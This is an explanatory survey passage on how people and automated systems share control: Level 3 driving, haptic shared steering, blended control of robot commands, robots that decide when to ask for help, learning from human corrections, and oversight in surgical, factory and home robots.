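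The American version of Drive Pilot shows why demand was weak. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors and later went bankrupt. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, now says the company was too early with the technology.

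TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* reports that BMW's Level 2 package for the iX3 costs €1,450, compared with €6,000 for Personal Pilot L3, and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h instead of 60 km/h. The Level 2 package is useful on far more trips, although the driver has to watch the road. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* reports that BMW also cites the cost of meeting regulations as a reason for moving away from Level 3.

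The difficulty of handover may be part of why BMW and Mercedes are pausing Level 3 systems. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* cites unnamed experts who doubt that a car can guarantee several seconds of safe driving after it has met a situation it cannot handle. Neither company gives this as its main reason. But the cost of these systems is hard to separate from the handover problem, since much of the expensive equipment lets the car keep driving, or stop safely, while it waits for someone to respond.

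Neither company has abandoned Level 3 for good. BMW is still developing it, according to Padeanu. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Mercedes intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in its production cars until after 2030. Auto.cz has more specific evidence against this. In June 2026 Georges Massing, who leads Mercedes's work on driver assistance, said that the company was not giving up on Level 3. Mercedes has also described a successor to Drive Pilot that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has not set a date.

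In the meantime, Mercedes is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can drive in cities and on motorways while the driver supervises. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California will get it in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Drivers using it will not be guaranteed 10 seconds to take over.

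## Sharing the controls

A Level 2 driver may have to correct the car without warning, which is easier if they are already steering alongside the software. Sheridan and Verplank called this sharing control. They distinguished it from trading control, in which the person and the computer take turns. A driver who shares control can correct a small mistake by turning the wheel a little harder, without switching anything off. But the driver and the software may try to steer the car in different directions.

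### Torque on the steering wheel

The usual form in cars is haptic shared control, which works through touch. A motor twists the steering wheel towards the angle the software has chosen while the driver twists it towards their own. The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, so whatever angle results from the two efforts steers the car. In the simplest version, the motor acts like a spring, with a torque proportional to the gap between the two angles:

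- T = k(θ_car − θ)

Here θ is the wheel's actual angle, θ_car is the angle the software wants, and k is the gain, or stiffness. If k is zero, the driver steers alone. If k is very large, the driver cannot move the wheel away from the software's angle, so the car in effect steers itself. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call this setting the level of haptic authority.

A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with a stiffness d that rises as the muscles tense. If we ignore friction and tyre forces, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

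- θ = (d·θ_driver + k·θ_car) / (d + k)

The wheel's angle is an average of the driver's and the software's target angles, weighted by the stiffness of the driver's arms and of the steering motor. If the driver's target is 10 degrees left, the software's is 10 degrees right and the two are equally stiff, the wheel points straight ahead. If the driver tenses until their arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel goes 5 degrees left. If they relax to a third of the motor's stiffness, it goes 5 degrees right. The driver can therefore take or yield control gradually, without pressing a button.

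Designers can ensure that the driver can overpower the steering motor by capping its torque. The simulator in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) had a cap of 5 newton metres. At the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, that is about 26 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.7-kilogram bag. The cap protects only a driver who is holding the wheel and notices the need to push.

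The right gain is hard to find. Abbink and colleagues observed that most researchers seemed to tune it by trial and error. A car can also vary the gain, for example by stiffening the wheel as the car nears the edge of the lane. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator that adjusted the guidance according to muscle activity in their forearms. This adaptive guidance reduced their workload and their risk of leaving the lane more than fixed guidance did, whether or not they were distracted. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel, which helps only when the software is steering correctly.

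### Lane keeping, effort and speed

Steering guidance usually improves lane keeping in simulators. In an early experiment that Abbink and colleagues describe, Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie found that guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the visual attention drivers needed by about 29%.

The gains can be small in absolute terms. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) is the best account of the disagreement over them, a written debate in which de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink take different positions. De Winter, the sceptic, cites an experiment on a narrow road in which guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. On a wider road, the distance fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type of guidance.

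Drivers in the narrow-road experiment also sped up, from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h on average. That gives the car about 15% more energy in a crash, which seems to outweigh the 1.3-centimetre benefit. The experimenters could prevent the speeding by fading out the guidance above a threshold speed.

De Winter points out that software keeps a car in its lane more accurately than people do, so nobody needs shared control for that alone. David Abbink, who advocates shared control, agrees and says its main benefit is keeping the driver ready for when the automation fails.

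### When the guidance stops

If drivers come to rely on the guidance, they should steer worse when it shuts down. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, 32 people drove at a steady 100 km/h, once unaided and four times with different kinds of guidance. Towards the end of each guided drive, the guidance shut down about 1.5 seconds before a bend. Participants knew this might happen but not when. The table shows their average maximum distance from the lane centre in that bend and in an identical one earlier in the drive.

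| Guidance | Earlier bend, guidance working (metres) | Later bend, guidance just stopped (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Only when more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| The same, but guiding back to the centre | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Compared with unaided driving, the strongest guidance reduced the largest deviation by 40% while it was working but increased it by almost half when it stopped. An extra 22 centimetres of deviation is tolerable in a lane 3.6 metres wide, and drivers recovered quickly. But each drive lasted only about seven minutes, and someone who has used such a system for a year might depend on it more. When the continuous guidance stopped, drivers who had been resisting it tended to swing towards the inside of the bend, presumably because the force they were pushing against had suddenly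 gone.

Guidance that acted only after a sizeable error left no clear aftereffect, since drivers did most of the steering themselves. It prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance did. But some people found its sudden starts and stops annoying and were more satisfied with continuous guidance at normal strength.

Shared control looks better when compared with full automation than with manual driving. In 2008, Frank Flemisch and colleagues simulated a sensor failure just before a curve. De Winter and colleagues report that the drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. That affects how much weight to give the result, but the result still supports Abbink's claim that people recover faster if they are already steering.

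### When driver and car disagree

Drivers in many of these experiments complained of fighting the wheel. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes conflicts over the manoeuvre from conflicts over the path. The driver and the car conflict over the manoeuvre when the driver wants to overtake but the car is steering to stay in its lane, and only over the path when both are set to overtake but would take different lines.

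Conflicts between the driver and the system over a manoeuvre can be dangerous. Griffiths and Gillespie put obstacles in the middle of the path their system was following. Drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers without it, because the wheel kept pulling them back towards the centre.

Abbink's group tried a system that adopted the neighbouring lane as its new target if the driver pushed the wheel hard enough and the surroundings allowed it. To drivers, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, with less resistance if they used the indicator. Lane changes became comfortable and the benefits for lane keeping remained. For sudden obstacles, the group made the wheel less stiff around the straight-ahead position, which made it easier to swerve either way. The driver chose the side and the guidance then helped complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, this led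 to fewer crashes than unaided driving, and drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

No software can always infer what a driver wants, and drivers have trouble inferring what the software will do. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues point out in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2019) that a torque conveys what the car is doing now but not what it plans to do in a few seconds. When the driver is already steering as the car would, the torque may be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the guidance is on, which is a form of mode confusion. Volvo's Pilot Assist therefore needs status lights, although continuous feedback through the hands is supposed to be the attraction of shared control.

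### Catching each other's mistakes

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a driver and a car could each avoid obstacles that the other missed. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles per run. Two obstacles were invisible to the driver, and the automation failed to detect another two. The participants knew this would happen but not when. They drove with haptic shared control, with an autopilot they switched on and off with a button, and with a safety system that took over the steering when it predicted a collision.

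| Scheme | Obstacles hit that both could detect | Hit that the driver could not see | Hit that the car could not detect | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot with a button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Safety system that takes over | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |

A driver or automation system working alone would have hit the 20% of obstacles it could not detect, so every scheme helped. But neither people nor the automation, working alone, hit any obstacle they did detect, so cooperation caused the nine hits in the table's first column of results.

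Haptic shared control had the fewest hits overall, but the differences between the three totals were not statistically significant. The clearest result is that the safety system did poorly with obstacles the driver could not see. Its motor was stronger than in the other schemes, but drivers probably resisted a sudden swerve that made no sense to them.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied a more realistic failure. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic in a simulator while the automation helped to steer. Once in each drive, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. In some drives, both driver and car applied torque throughout. In the others, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed, and resumed after the driver had let up for more than a second.

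People reacted sooner with shared control, needed less force and left more time before a possible collision. Reaction times differed by a large margin, about 1.3 standard deviations, but George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in each mode, which could explain some of the difference. They treat the results as preliminary because the participants were few, young and mostly from one university.

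Participants also reported feeling better understood by the car when its torque opposed theirs less, although the software followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to anyone. A wheel that resists them less can thus persuade drivers that the car can detect their intentions, even when it can't. Drivers who felt more in control also tended to react later to the failure, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

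### Cars that permit manual steering

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used Level 2 systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping when the driver moves the car within its lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Tesla's Autopilot stops steering, and the driver has to switch it back on. General Motors' Super Cruise also stops, but can resume after the driver returns to the centre of the lane and stops steering.

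The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

| Scenario | Owners with cooperative steering, compared with the others |
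|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side; similar answers about hands |
| Steady pickup | 26% more likely to steer; 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely to steer; 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people hesitate to intervene if they know they must reactivate the system each time. But most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, even if it did not. Her explanation can still hold if people become hesitant through using the car, without realizing that steering switches the system off.

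The survey recorded what people said they would do after watching a video, and they may behave differently when driving at 70 mph. The owners had also chosen their cars, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering. With only two makes on each side, it is hard to separate the effect of the design from that of the brand. But each side included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference alone does not explain the result. Mueller says there could be many reasons for it.

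Permission to steer is also of little use to someone who is not watching, like the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio.

### Sharing or taking turns

De Winter's strongest case against shared control concerns emergencies, where a slow or mistaken driver can spoil the automation's correct response. He uses results from a simulator experiment on swerving around a pedestrian, and assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He expects 1,000 such emergencies to produce 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control with strong guidance, and 228 if it shares control with weak guidance.

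The 99% figure is an assumption, and it applies only to emergencies that the car recognises. Abbink replies that last-second interventions serve a different purpose from ordinary steering, because no driver relies on emergency braking to keep a safe distance. This seems right, and a car could share ordinary steering but take over fully in the last second before a crash. However, the driver's hands would already be on the wheel and could interfere with the takeover, which is probably why the safety system in Bhardwaj's experiment failed.

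Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third participant, would divide control between driver and car according to how difficult the surroundings are. On a simple motorway the automation seldom needs correcting, and the car can give plenty of notice before a handover. In moderately complicated traffic the automation makes mistakes without warning, so he would have the driver share the steering. In a crowded city centre he expects that even shared control will need to be switched off. This is a hypothesis, and the boundaries will move as the software improves. One test-track comparison supports sharing control in moderately complicated traffic. The same software steered closely past a parked car both when drivers shared control and when they had to take over. Drivers preferred sharing control, although they felt the wheel push back.

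All three call for evidence from real driving. Abbink and colleagues already noted in 2011 that hardly anyone had studied long-term use, so the claim that sharing control keeps drivers skilled and alert over months is still mostly an expectation.

### Blending commands in robots

A person who moves a robot arm with a joystick often feels no force from the robot's software. The software instead combines the two commands before the arm moves. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave this approach a general form in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). In its linear version:

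- command = (1 − a) × human's input + a × robot's input

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and typically rises as the robot's estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that a good value of a depends on the task, the person's skill and preferences, and the robot's own uncertainty. The person cannot feel a and only sees the arm move differently from how they pushed the joystick.

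The formula can fail even when both inputs are safe. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and will hit it if it passes within 1.5 metres of the pillar's centre. The person steers to pass 2 metres to the left of the centre, and the software 2 metres to the right. With left as negative, the blended path passes the centre at −2(1 − a) + 2a, or 4a − 2 metres.

| Weight a | Where the robot passes | Result |
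|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 m left | Clears the pillar |
| 0.25 | 1 m left | Hits it |
| 0.5 | Dead centre | Hits it |
| 0.75 | 1 m right | Hits it |
| 0.9 | 1.6 m right | Clears the pillar |

Any weight between 0.125 and 0.875 causes a collision. A robot that starts by leaving most of the control to the person and takes more as its confidence increases may move from a safe weight into this range. The person may notice and push harder, but then has to overcome an influence they cannot see.

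*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) traces the failures of blended control to the assumption that the person and the machine will each do only one thing, when there may be several good ways round an obstacle. It adds that people may find it very hard to predict when a blend will fail. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used an automated search to look for failures in a simulated robot arm working near obstacles. The search found many kinds of collision under linear blending, even though the goal was never in doubt.

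### Working out what the person wants

One alternative is to average the costs of each action instead of the commands. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Shervin Javdani and colleagues give the robot a list of possible goals. Each movement of the joystick changes the probability of each goal. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

- expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost of that action for the goal

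Suppose the robot estimates that the person is equally likely to want to pass the pillar on either side. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost if the person wants left | Cost if the person wants right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Go right | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Go straight | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going straight is bad whatever the person wants, so the robot never chooses it. The same method lets an arm help before it has identified the person's goal. If two cups stand side by side, moving forward brings the hand closer to both. A robot that helps only once it is confident which cup the person wants can't give this early help.

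An exact solution would take too much computation, so Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the goal will become clear after the next step. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports that people reached their goals faster and with less input than when the robot first predicted a goal and then acted on it. People working side by side with a robot also spent less time idle and collided with it less often. In the 2015 study, however, users of a robot arm disagreed over whether they preferred hindsight optimization to blending. Some valued the speed, while others felt they had lost control.

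Listing every goal in advance is impractical outside a laboratory. Siddharth Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine avoided doing so in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their software learns by trial and error which actions tend to succeed, given the situation and what the person is doing with the controls. It then picks the action closest to the person's own among those it rates nearly as good as the best. Raising the tolerance for worse actions gives the person more freedom. The tests involved 12 people landing a spacecraft in a video game and 4 flying a real quadcopter, so they are weak evidence about robot arms.

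Recent systems start from robot policies that others have already trained on many tasks. Several use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SAPS* (2026) blends such a model's movements with a person's commands, so the person can steer the model without retraining it. *Assistron* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach with off-the-shelf models. *Casper* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer what the person is trying to do. The person's corrections can also serve as training data.

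A better policy improves the robot's commands, but a weighted average of those and the user's can still steer into the pillar. The robot may also do more damage when it misreads the user's intention, because it can carry out the wrong task skilfully. *Adaptor* (2026) warns that errors compound when a person wants something unlike the training examples. For instance, a robot trained mostly on people picking up mugs may try to grasp one that its user wants to push aside. Each wrong movement takes the arm into a position less like those in its training data, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the user has to work against the robot to move the mug.

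## Robots that decide when to ask for help

When a robot is about to grasp a mug that its user wants pushed aside, it could stop and ask. Otherwise the user has to notice the mistake and step in, which means they must keep watching the robot. If the robot asks at the right moments, the user can do something else.

### When the person steps in

Much of the research on when robots should ask for help comes from imitation learning, in which software learns to copy a person's actions. Software trained only on good driving has no examples to follow when it drifts towards the verge, because the person never drifted there. The DAgger algorithm let partly trained software control the machine some of the time while a person supplied the correct actions. At each moment, the machine carried out either the person's action or the software's, chosen at random with weighted odds. To the person this can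 feel like a lag in the controls, which makes their steering worse and spoils the training examples.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, instead gave the person uninterrupted control during each intervention. "HG" stands for human-gated. The loop runs as follows:

1. The software drives while the person watches.
2. When the person thinks the car is getting into danger, they turn the wheel to take over.
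3. They steer back to safety, and the software records only these recovery actions.
4. They press a button to hand control back.
5. After a batch of drives, the software retrains on everything recorded so far.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary cars. The version trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger version had one collision and left the road once, and a version that only copied recorded driving had one collision and left the road six times. Judging by the reported rates, the last two versions drove only about a kilometre each, and the researchers warn against reading much into the comparison.

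They also say the method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. It therefore depends on the kind of human monitoring that failed in Tempe.

But the interventions also showed how a robot might detect trouble itself. The software consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers used the disagreement between them as a measure of doubt. They recorded this measure each time the person took over and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the values. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

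### When the robot asks

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help for either of two reasons. One is novelty, again measured by disagreement between networks. The other is risk, the software's estimate of how likely it is to fail from its present position. Novelty alone would miss a robot that has jammed a ring against the side of a peg, a position it may know well. The loop is:

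1. The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests in 1% of time steps.
2. The software sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of past situations exceeded each one.
3. The robot works alone until it crosses either threshold, then requests help.
4. The person takes over, and the software compares their actions with what it would have done.
5. The robot resumes once its choices closely match the person's and the risk has fallen below the median of past values. This stricter test stops control from switching back and forth.
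6. The software retrains after each attempt.

The table gives results for a simulated arm threading a ring over a peg. The training figures are averages per successful attempt.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions in training | Human actions in training | Success alone after training | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | Nobody | None | None | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
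| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but kept them busy for longer. Hoque and colleagues calculate a supervisor's burden by multiplying the number of switches by the time each switch takes, then adding the total number of actions the supervisor takes during interventions. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes the person more than about 38 time steps. However, the formula leaves out the effort of watching, and HG-DAgger's supervisor also had to watch about 97 robot actions per attempt.

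ThriftyDAgger may also have succeeded more often partly because it had twice as many human actions to learn from. In a laboratory test in which a da Vinci surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of human help. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Robots that ask for help have a clearer advantage when one person supervises several of them. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions, and people played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, people did nothing but watch the robots, which completed only 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions. SafeDAgger, which asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ from the person's,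 completed 3.0 tasks with 22.1 interventions. Many of its requests were probably unnecessary, because such differences are often harmless, for example when an arm is moving through empty space.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot interrupts, but does not set a success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) start from a target success rate in *Robots That Ask For Help*, and the robot asks as many questions as it needs to reach that target.

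Their robot plans with a large language model. Told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, the model lists several possible next steps, including "an option not listed here", and scores each one. The scores add up to 1, but language models are often confidently wrong, so the robot cannot treat them as true probabilities. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that works even when the scores are unreliable:

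1. Collect past cases in which the right answer is known. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Note the score that the model gave the right answer in each case.
3. Choose a threshold that the right answer reached in the required share of cases. For 85% success with 400 cases, this is the 341st highest score, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every option that scores at or above the threshold.
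5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously than this so that they can reuse one set of 400 cases without recalibrating for each new task.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the model gives these scores:

| Next step | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes |
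| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.10 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. A robot that always picked the highest-scoring option would have chosen the plastic bowl. With a threshold of 0.35, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would act without asking. A higher target success rate lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

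A robot with a poor model also asks for help more often. If the model often gives the right answer a low score, the threshold has to fall to include those cases. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of their content, the planner needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. With either model, it chose the right plan about 87% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the guarantee does not depend on which model the robot uses.

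In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so a user would have been able to do little else while it worked.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so a robot that is nearly always right about cups could meet an 85% target while often being wrong about metal bowls, if metal bowls were rare.

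It also covers only the choice of plan, and assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the plan. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues' robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

New cases must also resemble those used for calibration. If the robot moves to a home where the right answer reaches 0.20 in only 70% of cases, the 85% guarantee no longer holds. The robot might not ask for help any more often than before, so its owner could learn of the problem only from its mistakes.

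Calibration is more complicated for tasks with several steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score the right answer received at any step. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control movement directly, choosing the threshold based on whether complete runs succeed.

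Finally, the guarantee holds only if people answer correctly. The Waymo in Austin was right to ask about the school bus, but the answer it got was wrong. If a robot asks for help in 60% of tasks and gets a wrong answer in a tenth of those, up to 6 more tasks in every 100 fail, which lowers an 85% guarantee to 79%.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested six vision-language models on simulated robot failures with known causes. Asking a person one question raised the models' results only to about the person's own reliability, between 0.70 and 0.81. For some failures, the robot's force sensor was a better source than a person. It identified the cause with a score of 0.99, while no method using camera images exceeded 0.55.

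One recommendation is that robots decide whether to ask for help using measured accuracy and stated losses from mistakes and interruptions, not the model's confidence. Suppose a robot diagnoses its failures correctly half the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and a wrong repair wastes ten minutes. Asking saves three minutes of repair time on average, so it is worthwhile if answering takes the person less than three minutes.

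### Learning from corrections

A correction can also prevent later mistakes if the software learns from it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches a robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. Whereas HG-DAgger copies such corrections, HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning, so it also learns from which attempts succeed and can improve on what the person showed it.

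HIL-SERL needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training for most tasks. It then succeeded in every test, while imitation learning succeeded in 49.7% on average. On most tasks, the imitation learning system was HG-DAgger with a matching amount of human correction. HIL-SERL averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

The researchers tested how much the corrections mattered by removing them on three tasks and supplying 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

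| Task | Success with corrections | Success without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 100% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

The dashboard task required human corrections, but the pan task did not. The share of time under human control fell to zero as training went on. Each skill was narrow, learned for one task in a laboratory. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

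Luo and colleagues advise people who correct a robot not to repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task, because the software then overestimates its chances of success. Short, specific corrections worked better.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used human corrections to train a general-purpose vision-language-action model. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) calls the training method RECAP. A second model estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and the software uses this estimate to label each of the robot's own actions as good or bad. It labels every human correction as good. After training, the robot is instructed to produce good actions.

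RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. Corrections don't account for all of the improvement, since the researchers raised output by 50% without them on a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts intervene inconsistently. Labelling every correction as good is therefore a simplification.

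*BEE* (2026) deals with this inconsistency by keeping the robot close to the person's movements only where their corrections are consistent. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. *OopsieRecover* (2026) tries to infer why the person stepped in, so that a correction about tilting one mug can apply to other objects. It achieved 61.0% progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

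People can also correct a robot by speaking. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) found that people could spot problems that cameras often miss, such as a gripper letting go too far above a shelf. But expert supervision is expensive, and in *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots improved without it by using models trained on videos of people to work out better actions after a failure. Their average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

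### Surgery

In most robotic surgery, a person decides when to intervene. A da Vinci robot locks its instruments if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer and stops if it detects certain faults in itself, but it does not assess whether the operation is going well.

If the surgeon decides that it isn't, the team may convert to manual surgery. They withdraw the instruments, move the robot's arms away, and continue with hand-held keyhole instruments or open the patient. The surgeon at the console is not sterile and has to scrub before touching the patient, so the bedside staff must cope alone at first. Teams often convert because of bleeding, scar tissue or a poor view, even though the robot is working properly.

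In the ROLARR trial (2017), David Jayne and colleagues randomly assigned 471 people with rectal cancer to robotic or conventional keyhole surgery. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of conventional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A low conversion rate is not always good, because a surgeon can persist with the robot for too long.

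Equipment failures can also force a surgical team to switch to a non-robotic technique. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. The team had switched in 7.3% of them. This is a share of reported problems, so it does not give the risk per operation.

Research robots do more on their own. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues had a robot clip and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. Its training data included spoken-style corrections, such as to move one arm slightly. The organs came from dead animals, so the test did not include bleeding or breathing, two common reasons for a surgeon to step in.

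### Factories

A factory arm can protect people just by detecting that someone is approaching, without estimating its own uncertainty. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. The revision incorporates methods for people and robots to share a workspace, which the organization had published in a separate specification.

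One method, speed and separation monitoring, makes the arm slow down or stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

- distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's stopping distance + safety margin

Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. Before it stops, the person walks 0.64 metres, and the arm travels 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, the arm needs a separation of about 1.1 metres. If it slows to 0.25 metres per second and can then brake to a stop in 0.1 seconds, it needs about 0.56 metres. The arm can therefore slow as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer still.

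The other main method, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. The revised standard refers to collaborative applications and drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole job, including whether the arm is holding a sponge or a knife.

These rules prevent injuries but do not correct the arm's mistakes. If it picks up the wrong part, a technician still has to notice, or the arm needs a separate way to ask for help.

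### Homes

Homes vary far more than factory cells, and no fence separates people from the robot. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. For chores that NEO cannot do alone, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely, using a virtual-reality headset to see through its cameras. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO before the launch, an employee operated it for every task she saw. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

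Each session also gives the company training data, much like the corrections in RECAP, so customers pay for a robot that the company improves using recordings from inside their homes. 1X said that lights on the robot would show when someone was operating it, and that owners would have to approve each session, could mark rooms as off limits and could have people blurred in the video. These controls limit what the operator sees, but the operator still has to see a room to tidy it.

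The recordings also pose a risk after the session ends. In 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that workers labelling images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them online, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said that the testers had agreed to the recording, though presumably they had not expected strangers to post the pictures.

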